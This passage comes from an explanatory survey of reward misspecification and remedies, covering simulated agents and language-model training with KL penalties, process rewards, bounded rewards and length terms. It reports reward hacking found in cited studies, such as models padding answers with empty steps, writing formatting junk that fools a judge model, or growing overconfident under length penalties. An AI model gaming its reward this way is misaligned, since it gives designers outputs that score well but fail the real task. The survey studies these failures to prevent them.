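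The rule prevented every drop in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments when the limit on the angle was correct. But it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. It also requires visit counts, which are hard to compute in a large environment.

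### More capable agents

Training an agent for longer increases optimisation pressure, and so does making it more capable. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested both in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, an early systematic study. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulators, which covered road traffic, a response to COVID, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the number of parameters in each agent's network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly, along with a clear change in the agent's behaviour.

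Four of the nine rewards had the right terms but the wrong weights. A designer who wants ships to favour busy lanes slightly, but sets the bonus too high, makes the same kind of mistake. Only one of the four, a traffic reward that penalised lane changes too lightly, is on Pan and colleagues' list of failures. But when they trained a Riverraid agent for longer on a reward that penalised jerky movement too lightly, its true reward rose at first and then declined. Wrong weights that do no harm in one comparison can therefore still do harm in another.

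Their clearest example of a sudden change involves a car joining a highway. The designer wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks let the car merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway then drove faster, which raised the average speed, but the stopped car's wait made the average commute much longer.

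The reward weights were the same for every network size, but only the larger networks found the behaviour that exploited them. Similarly, a ship agent that hasn't learned to navigate the busy lanes will take the quiet route whatever the bonus. A designer who tests only that agent may conclude that the bonus is harmless, then find that a more capable agent takes a longer route.

Greater capability can also raise the true reward. In another Riverraid test, the proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. Extra capability is harmful only when the behaviour it makes possible has a higher proxy return and a lower true return.

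These experiments used specialised agents in simulators. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys later work, much of it on language models and models that also handle images. It describes a similar mechanism, in which strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the data used to build its reward, where the reward is least reliable. Researchers have also reused Pan and colleagues' simulators to test remedies.

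### Staying near a trusted policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) begin their remedy, in *Correlated Proxies*, by asking what makes a proxy reasonable. They observe that designers usually have some familiar behaviour in mind, such as ordinary traffic, where higher average speed goes along with shorter commutes. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions of a reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimises the proxy and gets a lower true return than the reference policy did.

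Earlier theories often assumed that the proxy's error stays below some fixed amount in every state. Laidlaw and colleagues found that this doesn't fit many realistic cases, where the error can be arbitrarily large in some states. Their definition requires the proxy and true rewards to be correlated only over the states that the reference policy visits.

If past captains all took the 120-step busy route, an agent that takes it to earn a bonus does no worse than they did, so under this definition it hasn't hacked its reward. But the quiet route would have saved 20 steps, so a designer who hopes to improve on past practice needs a stricter test.

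To prevent hacking, Laidlaw and colleagues charge the agent for visiting states in different proportions from the reference policy. The usual KL penalty compares action probabilities instead, which can miss the consequences of a single choice. Take a fork where 1% of past ships chose the quiet branch, and an agent that always chooses it but otherwise sails as they did. Its KL charge is log 100, or about 4.6, no matter how long the branch is. Laidlaw and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence:

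χ² = Σ μ(s, a)²/μ_ref(s, a) − 1

where μ(s, a) is the share of time that the agent spends taking action a in state s, and μ_ref(s, a) is the same share for the reference policy. On a 100-step voyage without discounting, χ² is about 5 if the quiet branch takes 5 steps and about 50 if it takes 50. The penalty grows with the time spent in unfamiliar water.

This measure also gives a guarantee. Rescale both rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the reference policy's behaviour. If their correlation is r, then

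true reward = r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × remainder

where the remainder is uncorrelated with the proxy. Let g be the agent's average proxy reward per step, which the designer can measure. The remainder is unknown, but its average can't fall below −√(χ² − g²), because the agent can only exploit it by changing which states it visits. The agent's improvement over the reference policy is therefore at least

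r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive this limit and train the agent to maximise it, in effect assuming the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues' method maximises g − √((1 − r²)χ²) in the same units. Both expressions are positive exactly when g > √((1 − r²)χ²), so both methods identify the same policies as sure to beat the reference policy, but they can differ on which of those policies is best.

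At the fork, a correlation of 0.9 would require g to be at least 0.97 for the 5-step branch and 3.1 for the 50-step branch. A small improvement in the proxy can therefore justify a short departure from past practice, but a long departure needs a very large improvement.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty on traffic, pandemic control, insulin dosing and a language model. In every setting, penalising differences in visited states gave a higher true reward than penalising differences in actions. Liu and colleagues then compared their own method with Laidlaw's in five environments. Liu's method did better in the worst case, which is what it optimises. Its average reward was also higher and steadier over a wide range of correlations, which is more informative because the method doesn't optimise for that directly.

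Both approaches need a value for r. The designer can't observe the true reward at every step, but could estimate r from independent judgements of a sample of past behaviour. The guarantee also applies only where the reference policy sometimes goes. If no ship has ever used a passage, the correlation doesn't limit how bad that passage might be. An agent that relies on this guarantee therefore can't discover a new route, even a safe one.

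### Useful under limited pressure, ruinous beyond it

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a more extreme version of the rise and fall. In their model, a designer gives an agent a proxy that contains a limited amount of information about the true reward. The agent knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Under certain conditions, the outcome is catastrophic unless the proxy contains at least

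(1/p) × D

bits of information. Here p is the highest chance, over all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried. D is a KL divergence that grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

If the safety threshold is 0.5, optimising an unrelated reward would achieve about 0.01, and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 bits and the proxy needs 2.3 million bits, which is less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far larger, because describing one outcome of a complex task might take terabytes and a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of such outcomes. The theorem does not specify those figures, and they determine whether the requirement is prohibitive.

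The theorem also depends on strong assumptions. It treats the true reward of each outcome as independent of the others, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about a nearly identical one. A second version relaxes this by letting similar outcomes share a reward, but different groups of outcomes remain independent. Whether an outcome is attainable must also be unrelated to how good it is, and the designer must fix the proxy in advance and can't correct it later. Ship routing on a known map breaks the independence assumption, because two routes that differ by one cell usually have about the same true reward.

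The other half of the result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent under less pressure. This agent maximises

λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from an uninformed policy

where an uninformed policy is one chosen without knowing the environment or the true reward, and λ is the optimisation pressure. However little information the designer can provide, there is some proxy and some λ above zero with which the agent does better than any uninformed policy. The only further condition is that policies that look equally good in advance sometimes turn out to differ. The theorem doesn't reveal how to find the right λ or how large the gain will be, so a designer would still have to increase the pressure gradually and measure the results some other way.

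*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, November 2026) gives the word "catastrophic" a more precise meaning. It compares an agent's performance with the value of not deploying the agent and the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. In the paper's grid example, these values are about 7.8 and 0, so an agent that scores below 3.9 has lost more than half the difference. By this measure, a ship's arriving 20 steps later than necessary is catastrophic only if the delay wipes out much of what shipping achieved without the agent.

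### Errors with and without a known limit

The earlier limit on how much task return a capped bonus for busy lanes can lose applies however capable the agent becomes, because the cap holds in every cell, including cells that no agent has reached. In the three-route example, the task return settles at −120. More training or a larger network can't push it lower, because the ship already takes the route with the highest total reward. The task return is then 20 below that of the best route, which may be a larger loss than the designer will accept.

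When a reward is learned from data, its error can keep growing as the agent moves away from that data. Suppose a designer doesn't know the ship's fuel formula and estimates it by drawing a straight line through records at 12 and 14 knots. The true figures below use the formula from the Gulf of St. Lawrence agent, with no wind and a drag of 1.

| Speed in knots | True fuel use | Straight-line estimate |
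|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25.6 | −15.2 |
| 12 | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| 13 | 109.9 | 111.8 |
| 14 | 137.2 | 137.2 |
| 22 | 532.4 | 340.4 |

At 13 knots, within the range of the records, the estimate is less than 2% too high. At 22 knots it is 36% too low, and at 8 knots it is negative, as if the ship were producing fuel. An agent that has only tried ordinary speeds would do well with this reward, but one that discovers 8 knots would earn reward on every move. If fuel were the only cost, that agent would earn the most reward by never arriving.

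Even this error has a maximum on a finite map with a limited choice of speeds, but that maximum can't be determined from the records. The designer of a capped bonus can read the limit from the formula. Clipping a learned reward also sets a limit, though not necessarily a helpful one. The Arctic researchers clipped most of their features, which kept the linear reward within bounds at each step. Their agents could still collect this learned reward for up to 512 steps, and there was no separate task reward to discourage loitering.

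A cap on the bonus also doesn't correct errors elsewhere in the reward. If the ship's task reward used the straight-line fuel estimate, the agent could still gain reward by slowing to 8 knots, even with the busy-lane bonus removed.

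## Auxiliary terms in the training of language models

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this fits the framework used for the ship. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the episode is the whole response. The next state is always the old text plus the new token, so there is no equivalent of the current that pushes the ship off course. The discount factor is usually 1, and the task reward usually arrives only at the end, like a reward for reaching port.

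For maths and programming, a checker can compare the final answer with the correct one or run the code. For open-ended requests, researchers usually train a reward model on people's comparisons between pairs of responses. If the model gives two responses scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)). A second language model can also judge the responses.

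All of these rewards are proxies. As Wang and colleagues point out, a checker that scores only the final answer gives full reward to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes a further problem with reward models. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so a model in training soon writes text unlike anything the reward model was trained on.

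Designers add further terms to guide training or limit damage. The most common are a KL penalty, rewards for intermediate reasoning steps, and terms for length or format.

### A preference for familiar text

A KL penalty, with weight β, keeps the language model close to a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. As with shipping routes, the penalty acts partly as a frequency bonus, here for text to which the reference policy gave high probability. It can't rule anything out completely, because a language model gives every token some probability. But the divergence adds up over the response, so an average of 0.02 per token comes to 10 over 500 tokens.

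The auxiliary term is meant to keep the model near text that the reward model can score accurately. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a model moves away from such text. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

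If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score after reinforcement learning followed

gold score = d(a − b log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. The peak of this curve is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gold score is back at its starting level when d is e times as large. In terms of KL divergence, the model loses its whole gain at about 7.4 times the distance of the peak. Larger reward models and more preference data reduced the decline.

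In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, using a larger language model didn't make over-optimisation worse. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. By contrast, the simulated cars blocked a highway ramp only when their networks were large enough. The study compared only two sizes of language model, so it is weak evidence of what much more capable models would do.

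They also found that the KL penalty worked like early stopping. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was about the same with and without the penalty. The penalty only made the model settle closer to the starting model. They warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

### How much distance the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a model should move for a given amount of preference data. In their theory, the true rewards of responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward can't exceed

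σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. If K is much smaller than the logarithm, the model leaves some of the data's value unused. If K is larger, the extra distance can't raise this limit.

Because of the logarithm, extra data helps only a little. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second term from 7.1 to 13.3. So 500 times as much data justifies less than twice the KL budget and raises the largest possible gain by only 37%.

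The formula predicts a ceiling but doesn't explain why performance then falls. In the part of the proof that shows the ceiling is nearly attainable, the proxy is the correct average of the true reward given the data, so a higher average proxy score always means a higher average true reward. The fall must therefore come from errors in how real reward models use their data.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the best gold score depends on data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller reward models. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, a curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. This result barely distinguishes the two logarithmic curves, but tests with larger reward models favoured the square root. The researchers selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather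 than training a new policy, and reinforcement learning uses up KL divergence much faster than selection does.

### What the penalty prevents and costs

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares training with a KL penalty, without one, and with an alternative called gradient regularisation. The table gives some of the results. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and the win rate is how often a judge preferred the model's response to a reference response.

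| Model and reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, reward model (win rate) | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| 1.5 billion, model as judge (GSM8K accuracy) | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| 1.5 billion, rule-based checker (GSM8K accuracy) | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5 billion, rule-based checker (GSM8K accuracy) | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

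The penalty was useful when the reward came from another model. In similar runs with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, training without a penalty led to wrong answers full of brackets and made-up formatting tags, which the judge model scored highly. With a rule-based checker there was less to exploit, and the penalty mostly hindered the model, lowering the smallest model's accuracy by about eight points. Some developers, including the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams, have dropped the penalty for rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team has kept it for stability.

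Gradient regularisation penalises the squared size of the gradient, which shows how the average reward would change with small changes to the model's parameters. Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacks often sit on sharp peaks, where a slight change in the text, such as an extra bracket, changes the score a lot. The penalty steers training towards flatter regions, where they expect the reward to be more accurate, rather than towards familiar text.

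The program calculates the gradient once, moves the parameters a small distance along it, and calculates it again. In one set of runs, this increased the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the extra time was comparatively small.

A reward can also be wrong over a wide, flat region, which is the method's weak point. A bonus for busy lanes is wrong in this way because it overstates the value of every busy cell by a similar amount. A reward model's mild preference for longer answers may be another example. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could even favour such errors, though they didn't observe this. Their proof also assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model chooses among separate tokens. The evidence for the method therefore comes mainly from the experiments, which used small models.

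### Whether training finds new solutions

If a KL penalty favours text the earlier model was likely to produce, reinforcement learning might only make that model's existing solutions more frequent. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether training does more than this.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. The trained models did better than the originals with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the originals caught up and often solved more problems. The trained models' solutions were also fairly likely under the original models. This evidence suggests that training made good solutions more frequent but narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

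Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL*. They argued that earlier runs had been too short and had relied too heavily on maths, which the original models already knew well. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on maths, programming, science and logic puzzles, with a KL penalty whose reference policy they periodically replaced with the current model. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original model had failed on every attempt. But on some maths tasks, they found little or no increase in the range of problems the model could solve.

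Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a solution. Given hundreds of attempts, an original model can get the right answer through bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct. On recent competition problems, the trained model then stayed ahead of the original even with many attempts.

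A model that fails on every attempt may also still be able to solve the problem. If the original model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, 128 attempts have only a 1.3% chance of including a success. The KL penalty doesn't necessarily keep such a solution rare. If a correct answer receives a reward of 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises the chance of success from 0.01% to 69%. With β = 0.2, the multiplier is 148 and the chance rises to 1.5%.

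Training can reward a solution only after the model finds it. In the main runs of *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), a model saw each of about 8,000 maths problems roughly four times and wrote eight answers each time. With 32 answers to a problem, the chance of ever finding a one-in-10,000 solution is about 0.3%, unless practice on other problems makes it more likely. Longer and more varied training gives a model more chances to learn partial skills that it can combine. The two sides' results are therefore compatible, because short training mostly reweights what the model can already do, while longer training can sometimes make it practical to find solutions that were previously too rare.

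Replacing the reference policy, as *ProRL* does, also affects the penalty. In theory, the best policy after i replacements is the same as it would be with a single fixed reference and a penalty weight of β/i. Ackermann and colleagues found that lowering the weight didn't work as well. On a summarisation task, periodic replacement raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. They attribute the difference to long stretches of training between replacements, during which the gradient shrinks and the reward model becomes more accurate on the model's current output.

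### Rewards for reasoning steps

A reward for the final answer is sparse, so researchers also train process reward models, which score each reasoning step, usually for correctness. Adding up these scores creates the same problem as giving a bonus for every busy cell.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added a process reward model's scores for individual steps to the reward for correct answers. The language model learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing, some containing only one word or an emoji. In one response, the step "Understand pattern" scored 0.98, while a step consisting of the word "nothing" scored 0.13. Even the low score was positive, so adding more such steps increased the response's return, which reached 146.42.

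In the training runs, a correct answer earned 5, so 39 empty steps at 0.13 each were worth more than getting the answer right. Six steps like "Understand pattern" were also enough. Unlike the ship, the language model received no penalty per step, apart from any KL penalty for writing unusual text, so it could gain reward by adding steps that made no progress.

Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. Their Clip rule replaces each score r with

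min(r − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. A good step then earns 0 and a poor one loses reward, so extra steps can't increase the total. Their Delta rule gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The last step earns no step reward, and the one before it keeps its full score. For a response with K steps, the total is

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + r₍K₋₁₎ = r₁

Under the Delta rule, all the later scores cancel, much as potentials do, and only the first step's score remains. The rule can still change which response is best, because a language model chooses its first step, while a ship can't choose its starting cell. However, it can change the difference between two responses' total rewards by no more than the range of a single score.

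The Delta rule also leaves a small incentive to delay the answer. Training credits each step with the rewards that follow it, and under this rule they add up to the step's own score plus the reward for a correct answer. The final step gets only the reward for a correct answer, so writing another step first can look slightly better than finishing now. Applying Clip before Delta removes this incentive, because no step then has a positive score.

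Cheng and colleagues proposed judging a response by its worst step. Researchers already used the lowest step score to choose among finished responses, and Cheng and colleagues applied the idea to training. Their program multiplies each score by a weight that is much larger for low scores, so nearly all the reward comes from the worst step. Steps after the worst one get almost no credit or blame.

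The table applies each rule to a four-step solution with scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.94, and to the same solution followed by 50 empty steps that each score 0.13. It leaves out the reward for a correct answer and uses an illustrative threshold of 0.9.

| Rule | Four steps | With 50 empty steps added |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.85 | 10.35 |
| Clip | 0 | −38.5 |
| Delta | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Minimum | 0.94 | 0.13 |

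Gao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with several of these rewards and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems. The model solved 24.90% of the problems before training and 30.58% after training with a reward for correct answers alone. Adding the sum of the step scores to that reward reduced accuracy to 11.16% after one pass through the data, and further training reduced it more. Accuracy was 30.68% with Delta, 30.30% with Clip, and 31.44% with both.

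The remedies prevented the collapse. It is less certain that the model then learned anything from the step scores, since the best combination gained less than one percentage point over the plain reward. Across six models, though, adding the refined scores nearly always helped and also raised the chance that at least one of 16 answers was correct. This suggests that the training didn't simply narrow the range of solutions the models produced.

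In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training on summed scores collapsed after 25 steps. By step 80, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged about 30% on five maths tests, down from 39.5% before training. Training on the minimum score instead raised the average to 49.3% without using any correct answers. Training on correct answers alone gave 48.3%, and combining the minimum score with correct answers for a tenth of the problems gave 53.3%.

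That last figure depends heavily on one small test, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Averaged over the other four tests, the three methods scored between 45.3% and 46.0%. The combination had a clearer advantage with another 7-billion-parameter model. Runs with step scores also needed only about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy of training on correct answers alone, and this result is more secure than the gain in accuracy.

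The reported scores also come from the best saved version of each model. When training on the minimum continued without correct answers, accuracy fell sharply at about step 270 while the step reward rose. The model had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model scores each step without access to later ones, so its scores couldn't reflect the missing solution. Training on the minimum gives the model a reason to write fewer steps, since every further step might be the worst, whereas a sum rewards it for adding them. Similarly, a ship scored only by the quietest cell on its route might do best to stay in a busy harbour.

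Correct answers for a tenth of the problems prevented that failure, but training still collapsed at step 365 when Cheng and colleagues doubled the step rewards. The checker had accepted a few long, repetitive responses because they reached the correct answer, and within five updates repetition was widespread.

### Bounded rewards

A reward model's score has no natural upper limit, so a model that finds an error in it can keep gaining. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, limit the gain by comparing each response with a reference response to the same prompt. If their scores are r and r_ref, the model receives

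1/(1 + e^(r_ref − r))

This is always between 0 and 1. It equals the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer the new response to the reference.

The formula never changes which of two responses to a prompt scores higher, so with no KL penalty and unlimited training, the best response would be the same as before, even if it exploits an error. The formula does change how much the model gains by pursuing that response. Raising the score from level with the reference to 1 point above it adds 0.23 to the reward, but going from 5 points above to 6 adds only 0.004. With a KL weight of 0.01, that last point is worth an extra divergence of only about 0.4, compared with 100 without the formula.

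The model receives its score once, at the end of the response, so capping that score also caps the total, unlike the ship agent's cap on each step.

Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model for one pass through the data and had another language model compare its responses with those of the starting model. The win rates are corrected for response length, and 50% means no change.

| Reward | Win rate | Average length |
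|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around a running average | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Bounded comparison with a reference | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Clipping probably failed because its upper limit rose with the running average as the model found higher-scoring text. In a separate test, a fixed upper limit reduced reward hacking. Raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate but lowered the reward model's score, which fits the earlier finding that a KL penalty acts like early stopping.

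The very low win rate for the raw score comes from a model trained well past its best point, so early stopping would have avoided much of the damage. In practice, the bounded reward helps mainly by keeping the win rate high for longer, which makes it easier to stop at the right point. It helped less with GRPO, a training method that doesn't use a separate network to predict returns. Fu and colleagues think this supports their view that the bounded reward works mainly by keeping such a network's predictions stable.

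### Format and length terms

Many reward functions for maths problems include a term for putting the answer in the required format, so that the checker can find it. Ackermann and colleagues found that a small model trained without regularisation focused too much on this term. With gradient regularisation, it followed the format slightly less well but solved more problems. Format is much easier to learn than mathematics, so a model can raise its reward quickly by perfecting the format, even when the format and correctness terms are both free of errors.

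Something similar can happen with a single reward for correct answers. In a run on MATH without regularisation, accuracy on the hardest fifth of the problems rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. Accuracy on the easiest fifth ended higher than it was at step 250. Easy and hard problems count equally toward the average reward, so the model could raise it by gaining more on easy problems than it lost on hard ones.

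Length terms usually correct for a reward model's bias towards long answers. The simplest is a penalty for each token, like the ship's step penalty. But penalising length doesn't necessarily reduce over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that learn from preference data without a separate reward model. Adding a length correction to these methods changed the trade-off between distance and win rate, but it didn't relieve over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

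Lamparth, Fein and colleagues give a possible reason in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). Features such as length, confidence and flattery are correlated in the text that reward models learn from. If a designer penalises one, the language model can shift to another that also raises its score. They tested this by subtracting λ points for every 100 tokens while training a 3-billion-parameter model, with four runs for each value of λ.

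| Measure | No length charge | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence stated by the model | 80% | 84% |

The length penalty shortened the model's output, but the model also became less accurate and more confident. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a designer who checked only that and the average length would have judged the penalty a success. Models trained without the penalty kept their original accuracy and confidence, which shows that the penalty caused the change.

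Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that hedging takes words and that reward models tend to score confident text highly. Under a length penalty, the model can use fewer tokens by leaving out hedges, with little loss in the reward model's score. It may also have left out working that helped it reach the right answer, which would lower accuracy whether or not the reward model favoured confidence. Training on the length penalty alone would help separate these explanations. One feature the researchers measured, how often the model gave in when a user disagreed, didn't change significantly under the penalty.

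A related problem appeared in a test of a published method for removing length bias from reward models. Across five reward models, the method cut the average correlation between score and length on one set of prompts from 0.316 to 0.037, but this figure pooled responses to different prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, four of the five corrected models tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of those the bias was stronger than the original one, whether that had been towards longer or shorter answers. With one of the corrected models, choosing the highest-scoring response lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 3.6 points. Training compares a language model's responses with others to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts is the one that affects what the model learns.

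Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score based only on a fixed set of responses can show whether a correction worked. They constructed four cases with identical responses, reward scores and true rewards in the test set, but different starting models. In one case, the corrected reward improved the trained model without side effects. In another, it improved the model but also increased a different bias. In the other two, the trained model became worse, with or without a new bias. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed included enough measurements of the trained model's behaviour to distinguish these cases.

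## Testing whether a term has biased the agent

A trained ship may take a long route through busy lanes because of the bonus, because it trained too briefly to find a better route, or because its action mask blocks the direct passage. Fairly simple tests can separate these explanations, and two studies of how people write rewards suggest that designers need such tests.

### How often rewards go wrong

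*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars. Thirteen clearly included shaping terms, such as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane or a penalty for changing lanes. Of the ten papers examined closely, eight used shaping, and none of those eight explained which part of the reward was the task and which was shaping.

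For nine papers, the reviewers could calculate the return of two imaginary drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return. The reviewers also calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked would score better. Even the strictest reward allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as they estimated for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.)

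These calculations belong to a list of eight sanity checks, most of which a designer can run before training. Others look for missing outcomes or for two terms that count the same outcome. For the ship, the equivalent calculation is whether a busy route of 120 steps scores higher than a quiet one of 100. If it does, and the designer wouldn't accept 20 extra steps to take the busy route, the reward has a fault. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards, and warned that some of the checks are impractical to do by hand in complex traffic.

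In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning write a reward for a small grid game. The agent's goal is to be fed for as many steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. Participants chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Every available algorithm could learn from a reward for being fed alone, but 97% of participants added shaping.

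When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards made the right policy optimal, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave the agent 0.5 for each step it was hungry but not thirsty. With the food far away, the best policy under that reward was to stay by the water, because the small rewards added up to more than the agent would gain from the trip. This is the same problem as the ship's detour. Most participants (83%) had set their numbers by asking how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

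Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants overfitted their reward to an algorithm or its settings. They counted a reward as overfitted if another reward the same participant had tried did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This standard is demanding, since a reward had to compare well with the participant's other rewards under all three algorithms.

Researchers have since tried to turn such checks into tools. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for how closely a reward's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) builds the reward from desired outcomes and fits the weights to people's preferences. Both methods still need a person to decide whether using a busy lane is worth 20 extra steps.

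### Scoring outcomes

A designer would start by measuring how well the voyage met its goals, including whether the ship arrived, how much fuel it burned, how late it was and whether it ran aground. Each outcome should be reported separately, because a weighted total would reintroduce the trade-offs being tested. The training return can't replace these measurements because it includes the bonus.

Outcome scores can show that the agent did worse, but not why. To find out, the designer can calculate the return a better route would earn under the training reward. Suppose the ship took the busy route for a return of −60. If the quiet route would have scored −100, the reward is at fault. If it would have scored above −60, the agent failed to learn it. Knox and colleagues recommend a similar comparison, in which the designer edits an observed drive just enough to remove the bad behaviour and checks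 whether its return falls. Five of the eight shaped driving papers didn't report returns, so readers couldn't tell whether collisions came from the reward or from poor learning.

The list of outcomes can also be incomplete. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested systems in which a language model writes a reward, trains an agent on it and revises it. One simulated robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored at least 75% on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. On humanoid walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 trained policies scored above 75%. Two of the researchers watched recordings and judged all nine unnatural.

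They also wrote policies by hand that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well. Testing a deliberately bad policy takes little effort for ships too. If a ship scripted to circle in a busy lane scores well, the scoring method needs fixing before anyone uses it to judge a trained agent.

### Removing one term

The designer can test whether the frequency bonus hurts performance by training agents with and without it and changing nothing else. The ship agent's published ablation also removed the progress term, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus.

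Agents trained with and without the term both need enough training before they are compared. In *NFQ2.0* (2025), agents learning a cart-pole task with a shaping term had good policies by episode 70. Without the term, some runs didn't find the goal area until around episodes 145 and 210. A comparison at episode 100 would have shown a large benefit from shaping, but much of the difference was in how fast the agents learned.

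In a small environment, the designer can avoid this problem by calculating the best policy for each reward exactly, as Booth and colleagues did with a standard planning algorithm. The result has no training noise, but it doesn't show what an agent learns in limited time.

An ablation can also miss a harmful term if another part of the design has the same effect. If the action mask already confines the ship to the lanes, removing the bonus changes nothing. The bonus could still do harm once someone relaxes the mask.

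The result may not carry over to other training settings either. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them did at the game. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had almost no correlation (0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings). A designer who changes the discount factor or the algorithm should therefore repeat the ablation.

### Sweeping the weight

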